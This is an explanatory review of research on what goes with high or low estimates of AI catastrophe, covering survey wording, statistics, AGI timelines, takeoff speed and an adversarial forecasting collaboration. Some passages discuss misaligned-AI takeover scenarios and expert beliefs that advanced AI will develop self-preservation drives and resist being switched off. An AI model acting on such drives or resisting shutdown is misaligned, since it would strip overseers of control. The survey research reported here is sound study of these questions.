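# What goes with high and low estimates of AI catastrophe: beliefs, expertise, employer, community and behaviour

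## What do these estimates measure, and how can they be compared with the people who give them?

Many people who build, study or write about artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Most of them worry that people will build systems more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. Some also worry that people will deliberately use AI to kill or to seize power. Such an estimate is informally called P(doom), the probability of doom. "AI catastrophe estimate" is a plainer term for any stated probability of this kind, whatever its exact wording.

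*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists published estimates from well-known individuals that range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median is usually 5 to 10%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI companies, uses two higher figures: 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 75% from the AI Futures Project, for a future in which companies race at full speed.

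People whose estimates differ this much have access to much the same public evidence, so researchers have looked for differences in their other beliefs, training, employers and friends. That search depends on what the estimates mean.

An estimate of AI catastrophe, such as 10%, expresses how strongly one person expects the event. It is not a frequency like a road-death rate, because nobody can count past cases in which a species built something more capable than itself. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a bare percentage therefore sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data supports. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, the research project behind the longest-running survey on the question, concedes much of this objection. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its survey methods, Grace calls researchers' answers rough estimates, but replies that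 every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, usually an unspoken one.

Someone comparing groups of people can leave much of this dispute aside. If one group says 20% and another says 2%, that difference still describes the groups, even if both are badly wrong about AI. But the comparison only works if both groups had the same event in mind.

### Different events under one name

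In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". That estimate is for extinction by about 2036. Shendruk, responding to the post, restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is a much stronger claim.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about a wider range of outcomes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked AI researchers how probable it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A world in which everyone survives but machines permanently hold power over people counts as a catastrophe under this wording. The question has no time limit.

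Another question in the same survey was broader still. It asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since extinction is only an example, each respondent had to decide what else to include, perhaps a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people.

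It is unclear how much of the researchers' probability is for literal extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers in January 2024 nonetheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

In an earlier expert survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" at about one in three. In the 2023 survey, the average respondent gave 18% to outcomes that are bad on balance and 9% to the worst category. The total of 27% is not far from the earlier figure, so comparing one in three with 5% would exaggerate any fall in experts' concern.

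Estimates differ, too, in what they take for granted. The HLMI question yields a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that the machines exist. An unconditional estimate has to allow for the chance that they never arrive, or arrive after the deadline. Suppose that catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all of the work people do. Then

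P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100).

Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does, should put the overall chance of disaster at 20%. So should someone who is certain that AGI is coming and puts the danger at 20%, though the two disagree about both probabilities. One person could also hold two different estimates without contradiction. The AI Futures Project's 75% is conditional on a full-speed takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it), while Samotsvety's 25% is not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* therefore treats the 25% as a cautious lower case.

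### Where the numbers come from

Most of the evidence on groups comes from surveys of people who publish AI research. These surveys reach thousands of people who know the technology, but few of them have any particular skill at forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have far fewer participants, who spend much longer on each question and debate their answers with one another. The main example is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with documented records of unusually accurate forecasts of near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about AI progress, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so differences in wording cannot explain gaps between the groups.

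A few small surveys question specialists in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI under control, and these specialists tend to give high estimates. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports one of these surveys, and a commenter on it ranked the survey's figures about fourth highest among some 15 estimates. The estimates in that ranking don't all cover the same risks, since one of the others covered only a single way in which AI's goals might go wrong and another covered only AI that works against people.

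Public statements by individuals are the hardest to compare, because each speaker chooses which event to describe, by what date it might happen, and when to speak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the odds of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this as evidence of extinction risk, although a civilization can go badly wrong and recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which can't honestly be converted into a percentage (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

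The choice of respondents can affect the results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a close copy of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard question included an extra parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, offered bands instead of asking for a number, and was asked more than two years later. No one knows how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

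### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 edition.

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 15% responded. The invitation offered $50 and mentioned only the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. The 85% who didn't respond may still think differently from those who did.

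To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of questions. Almost everyone got the five-outcome question, whose median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome is the survey's headline result. Each person also got one of three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
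| Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference between the last three rows must come from the wording. Respondents gave higher probabilities for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, which is illogical because the first is only one form of the second. The gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture.

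The top row, "Extremely bad", has the lowest mean even though it includes extinction, disempowerment and other outcomes. Respondents had to divide 100% among five categories, which probably lowered the number. A difference of a few points between two groups therefore means little unless both answered the same question in the same format.

Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect of format, from Karger and colleagues' (2023) report on the 2022 tournament. Some college graduates in that study saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way. Grace doubts that people who say 5% mean one in a million, since they would round so small a number to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave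 answers far above 5%, and as far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once.

If the effect is real, it distorts the absolute level of the estimates more than it distorts comparisons between people who answered in the same format. The exception would be a comparison between a group used to thinking in long odds and one that isn't, and superforecasters and AI researchers may well differ in this way.

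### Medians, means and correlations

People cite different figures from the 2023 survey, all accurate, that give very different impressions of it. The headlines used the median, 5%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the mean, 14.4%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

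If ten people gave estimates of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 25 and 80%, the median (the value with half the group on each side) would be 5% and the mean (the sum divided by ten) would be 14%. If the highest estimate rose to 99%, the mean would rise to almost 16% and the median would stay the same. Real answers are also lopsided, with most people near the bottom and a long tail of high numbers, so the same respondents can have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

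In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median answers to the five-outcome question add up to only 75%, although each person's answers add up to 100%, and so do the means.

The mean and median can also change independently. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 14%. A year later it was 9%, while the median was 5% both times. The typical researcher's answer had not changed, but fewer people were giving high answers. A high median means that a group's typical member is worried, but a high mean may be due to a handful of people who are close to certain.

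For traits that come in degrees, such as years of experience, researchers often report a correlation coefficient, r. With x as the trait, y as the estimate, and x̄ and ȳ as their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The top of the fraction is positive when people above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other, and the bottom scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. An r of 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship. The square of r is the proportion of variation the two quantities share, so an r of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation in people's estimates unaccounted for.

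Long tails can also distort correlations. Among the ten imaginary people, the single answer of 80% accounts for 82% of the variation in the estimates, measured by the sum of squares. Any r calculated from that group would depend mostly on whether that one person was high or low on the other trait. A common remedy is to replace each answer with its rank, from lowest to highest, before calculating r.

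### Three ways to read a link

Suppose a survey finds that AI safety researchers give higher estimates than other AI researchers. The work may have raised their estimates, because people who study how AI could go wrong meet more arguments for danger and more colleagues who accept those arguments. Or the high estimates may have come first, since people who expect disaster have more reason to take a job preventing it. Something else may also have caused both. For example, someone who read a lot of online essays about AI as a teenager might come away with both a high estimate and an interest in the field.

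All three explanations predict the same gap in the survey, and all three could be partly true. They differ a good deal in how much an outsider can learn from the gap. If safety researchers learned something true about AI through their work, their higher estimates reflect knowledge that other researchers lack. If the field simply attracts worried people, its average mostly reflects who joined.

Timing helps to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could ask students for their estimates and ask again some years later, when a few of them have gone into safety work. If those few already gave high estimates as students, the job cannot have caused them, although the teenage essays still might have. Ruling out a background cause like this usually takes random assignment, and researchers could hardly assign people's careers at random, though they could assign a reading list that way.

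## Do people who expect AGI sooner, or a faster takeoff, give higher estimates?

Scott Alexander argued on the blog Slate Star Codex (2017) that expecting AGI soon and worrying about AI catastrophe are separate beliefs. Somebody can expect AGI within ten years and think it perfectly safe, or expect it in a hundred years and want to start preparing now. He was objecting to popular accounts, which often assume that anyone who worries about catastrophe must expect AGI soon, and that a good argument for a distant AGI would therefore remove the worry. Alexander added that past research had found only a modest correlation between short timelines (early expected dates for AGI) and high estimates of risk.

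Later evidence mostly supports this view of timelines. Takeoff speed may matter more, but the data on it are much thinner.

### How far timelines can move an estimate

If the risk of catastrophe given AGI stays the same, an estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rises only in proportion to the chance of AGI by 2100. Suppose two people both put the risk given AGI at 20%. One thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, so they should put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The other thinks it has a 95% chance, so they should say 19%. Their estimates of catastrophe differ by less than a factor of two, even though they disagree a great deal about whether AGI will arrive by 2100.

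Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century would at most double their estimate of catastrophe if they became certain it would arrive. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive could alone produce a tenfold gap between two people's estimates only if one of them gave it a chance of 10% or less.

Few people who study the question are that doubtful. In the spring 2026 survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

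In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that, by the end of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 20%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

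If catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. This calculation is rough, because the median of a group's ratios need not equal the ratio of its medians. Still, the conditional risks differ by a factor of about 170, and the skeptics were, if anything, slightly more confident that powerful AI was coming.

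The exact date of AGI can matter in a way this calculation leaves out. If the danger lasts for as long as AGI exists, a person who expects AGI in 2035 must count 65 dangerous years before 2100, while a person who expects it in 2090 must count only ten. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the conditional risks are 48% and 10%. The difference is sizable but far smaller than a factor of 170. It shrinks if most of the danger falls in a short period after machines overtake people, which is an assumption in many arguments about loss of control.

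### Timelines and risk estimates in the same people

In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. They also gave the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the median was 25%. The correlation between the AGI year and this probability was r = −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk.

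The square of −0.25 is 0.0625, so timelines and risk estimates had only about 6% of their variation in common. With so few people, even that figure is uncertain. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert r into a quantity z, whose sampling error follows a bell curve more closely:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3) = 0.134.

Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.01. The survey is therefore compatible with a fairly strong link, and only just compatible with none. The interval assumes a random sample, but the survey's sample was not random.

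Everyone in the survey gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, so presumably nearly all of them were confident it would arrive by 2100. Differences in that confidence could therefore explain almost none of the correlation. If the correlation is real, it is probably because people who expect AGI sooner also think it will be more dangerous once it arrives.

People who expect AGI sooner might reasonably give higher estimates, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control such systems and for the field of AI safety to grow. But some of the most useful research may only be possible on systems that are already close to AGI. If so, extra decades before then would help less than they seem to. A delay could also let less careful developers catch up. So a person could think hard about timelines and conclude that they hardly affect the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built.

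The true link might be a good deal stronger than −0.25, because these respondents had such similar timelines. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036. When everybody expects AGI at about the same time, timelines can't account for much of the disagreement about anything else. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and there is a standard correction for it. If the timelines in a wider population are k times as spread out, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation there would be

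r(wide) = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²).

For k = 3 this gives −0.61, and the shared variation rises from 6% to more than a third.

The relationship may not stay the same over so wide a range. The respondents' AGI dates had a standard deviation of perhaps four years, judging by the spread of the middle half, and their risk estimates had one of 24 percentage points. With r = −0.25, this implies that risk estimates fall by about 1.5 points for each extra year before AGI. A straight line through the group's averages, a 34% risk and AGI in 2034, would then reach zero for someone who expects AGI in about 2057. Many AI researchers expect AGI later than that and still see some risk, so the decline must slow at some point, and the correction is probably too large.

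Imprecise answers can also weaken a correlation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes this 69-year gap to framing. People whose dates depend so much on the wording may not have firm timelines. If half the variation in both timelines and risk estimates were random noise, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as −0.25.

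The questions put to the safety leaders had similar ambiguities. The risk question covered disasters from any cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed. Some respondents said they gave later dates for AGI because manual jobs were included.

The same people's timelines were more closely related to their priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the community's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

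### What happened when timelines shortened

If short timelines cause high estimates, then estimates should rise when news about AI makes people expect AGI sooner. The AI Impacts surveys allow a test of this because researchers answered one in the summer of 2022 and another in October 2023, and ChatGPT was released in between.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
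| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome | – | 48% | 38% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome did not change and the mean fell by more than a third. In the six years before that, the expected date barely changed, but researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome halved.

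Respondents estimated the risk conditional on HLMI being built, so they had no reason to change their answer just because HLMI had become more likely this century. The comparison can therefore only show whether expecting HLMI earlier made it seem more dangerous. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time, and in 2023 it added four publication venues to the original two. The new venues probably matter little, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full sample.

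The events that persuaded researchers that AI was advancing quickly also drew the attention of governments and the public. Six concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their estimates during the project, which began shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Three of the six said the reason was that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Similarly, faster progress may have raised AI researchers' estimates while the hope of a better response to AI risk lowered them.

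A stronger test would follow the same people over time and check whether those whose timelines shortened most also raised their risk estimates most. The closest 2026 paper is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. On the scale it used, electricity is at level 8, and the top level, 10, is reserved for changes as large as the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

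These people had come to expect AI to have a larger impact, but the scale doesn't distinguish good impacts from bad, and the results don't include estimates of catastrophe. On a separate question in the 2026 round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, which suggests that the panel had not become pessimistic. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, although their median date for AGI, 2047, was three years earlier. No published survey seems to have tracked both timelines and catastrophe estimates in the same people through 2026.

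### Takeoff

Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive may still disagree about whether machines far beyond human ability will follow within months or only after fifty years.

A fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose the first human-level systems have a hidden flaw in their goals that would be fatal in a much more capable system, and researchers have a 30% chance of finding it in any given year. They would have a 97% chance of finding it during a ten-year takeoff, but only a 16% chance during a six-month one. Governments are slower than researchers, and a law that takes three years to pass would come too late to affect a one-year takeoff.

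A slow takeoff also has dangers. Over several decades, many companies and states would acquire powerful systems, and any of them might misuse one. Competition could also push people to hand over one decision after another to AI, with no single step alarming enough to make them stop. A very fast takeoff might leave one developer far ahead of the rest, and one developer may be easier to supervise than twenty. Also, if AI makes all research ten times faster, safety researchers could do ten years' work in a year. This would help with a problem like the hidden flaw, provided that the AI doing the research does not share it.

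One of several questions about takeoff in the AI Impacts survey describes an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and so speeds up its own improvement. According to the argument, this could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct.

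Respondents were more cautious when the questions became concrete. In 2023 the median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years. For a dramatic rise in the rate of technological progress, the medians were 20% and 80%. These answers don't strictly contradict the even odds they gave the argument, which allowed up to five years and was only about what could happen. But in Slate Star Codex, Alexander noticed the same mismatch in the 2016 answers. He suggested that researchers may find the argument logical without believing that the explosion will happen, or may not know what the term means.

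The oldest evidence linking takeoff to risk comes from Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts does, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years, of reaching that level.

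| Group | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

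The two groups that expected a faster takeoff also gave much higher estimates of catastrophe. Expected dates matched the estimates less closely. The philosophy group and the most-cited authors gave dates for HLMI only two years apart, but the philosophy group's estimate of catastrophe was more than twice as high.

As a rough calculation, suppose that catastrophe requires machines to far surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI. The AGI group thought this 1.8 times as likely as the most-cited authors did, and its estimate of catastrophe was three times as high. Takeoff would then explain a good part of the difference, but the AGI group must also have thought such machines were more dangerous. The philosophy group's estimate of catastrophe was 2.25 times that of the most-cited authors, and takeoff would explain a factor of only 1.2.

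With only four groups, though, it is hard to separate takeoff expectations from other differences between the groups. The attendees of the AGI and philosophy conferences had come to events that Müller or Bostrom helped organize, and the philosophy group did little technical work. Either of these differences could explain the higher estimates. A pattern between groups also may not hold within them, so the AGI attendees who expected the fastest takeoff may have been no more worried than the other attendees at that conference.

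The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study had a much larger disagreement of this kind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics were 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100, so they apparently expected AI to surpass people at most work several centuries before displacing them as the primary force. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

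This disagreement could explain much of the gap in their estimates for 2100, since humans who remain in charge until 2450 are unlikely to lose everything to AI before 2100. The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, which included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The skeptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But some of this convergence must come from the wider set of disasters rather than the longer period.

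The displacement question is also an imperfect measure of takeoff, because a person might expect AI to become vastly more intelligent than humans by 2060 and still expect humans to keep power for centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* therefore lists the skeptics' timelines for superintelligence as a topic for further research. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose the participants for their disagreement about risk. Comparing only people with very high and very low risk estimates makes any related belief look more closely tied to those estimates than it would among people in general.

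No published analysis appears to correlate takeoff beliefs with catastrophe estimates across individuals. Alexander lacked similar data in 2017 when trying to work out how many AI researchers expected AI to be soon, explosive and dangerous. About 50% expected it soon, 40% expected it to be explosive and 70% expected it to be dangerous. Multiplying the three gave 14%, but that assumes the beliefs are unrelated. If they are related, the true share could be anything from 0 to 40%.

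The individual answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are now public. Of the respondents, 1,714 gave usable answers about the date of HLMI, and some also answered the questions on an intelligence explosion. Researchers could therefore use the data to check whether respondents who expect a fast takeoff give higher estimates.

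## Which other beliefs separate people with high and low estimates?

People who agree about when AGI will arrive and how fast it will then improve may still disagree about what it will be like. Some expect a powerful tool that does what its owners want, while others expect something closer to a new species with its own aims. The most detailed evidence on these beliefs comes from a survey of AI experts and an eight-week debate between people with very high and very low estimates.

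### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Roughly 10% of the 1,090 people who received the email invitation responded. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

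Field found that respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who held this view, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

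| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
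| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Correlations like these show which statements go together, but not whether experts divide into two camps. The same pattern would appear if respondents were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents evidently hold parts of both. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

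Safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were very few of them. Field puts them at 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. However, every mean in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements. Most came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. The gap between safety researchers and academics on whether risks are overstated is about three and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. But seven people drawn mainly from one fellowship are likely to be more alike than seven safety researchers chosen at random.

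In this small sample, safety researchers and academics hardly differ on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, even though this is the belief most central to the agent view. They differ far more on whether people could switch such a system off.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low estimates?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that intelligent systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any final goal. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. 58% knew little or nothing beyond the name of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their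 supervisors. The share was 33% for the AI alignment problem itself.

Experts are often unfamiliar with technical terms outside their own specialty. In the same survey, 43% knew no more than the name of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers account for some of this difference, since the seven of them gave the statement a mean rating of 1.29, which implies that none agreed with it. If all seven knew the term well, the share agreeing among the others who knew it would be just over 20%, still well below 41%.

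Other links were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two shared about 5% of their variation. It is also unclear which causes which, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts them. A short passage about AI risk that Field included in the survey barely changed respondents' answers.

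A more basic limitation is that Field did not ask for probabilities. Whether people agree that risks are "overstated" depends on whose statements they have in mind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might agree after hearing estimates of 50%, or disagree after hearing a colleague dismiss the subject.

If people gave low estimates mainly because they didn't know the arguments, skeptics should become more worried after spending weeks studying them. The 2023 project run by Rosenberg and colleagues came close to testing this.

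### Eight weeks of debate

The project was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 11 skeptics from the 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during that tournament. All 11 skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts.

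The organizers expected members of the concerned group to give estimates above 10%. They recruited first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the 11 members also had strong public records in short-term forecasting.

The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's view. The rest of the debate was on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

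| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Their reasons had little to do with the skeptics. Besides the three who credited the growing attention to AI risk, one participant decided that modern humans had driven related human species extinct less often than the participant had thought. Another shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive. The study doesn't count that outcome as a catastrophe, so this participant may have been just as worried as before, even though their estimate fell.

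After eighty hours with the case for danger, five of the skeptics had raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four had lowered them. This counts against unfamiliarity as a general explanation for low estimates, though these skeptics were unusually hard to persuade. They had already spent months on the 2022 tournament and kept their estimates below 1%, so people whom the arguments could easily persuade may no longer have been among the skeptics when the project began.

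The groups also largely understood each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the best three arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' views mostly matched what the opponents wrote. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' account left out one argument made by some concerned participants, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

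Adversarial collaborations like this one often produce little convergence. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments together, which isn't possible for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

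### What would change their minds?

Instead, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes, meaning events that could be observed by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave a few others about an hour each.

For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened. The organizers could then calculate the estimate each person should give if it didn't happen, because the two possibilities must average out to the person's present estimate:

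P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

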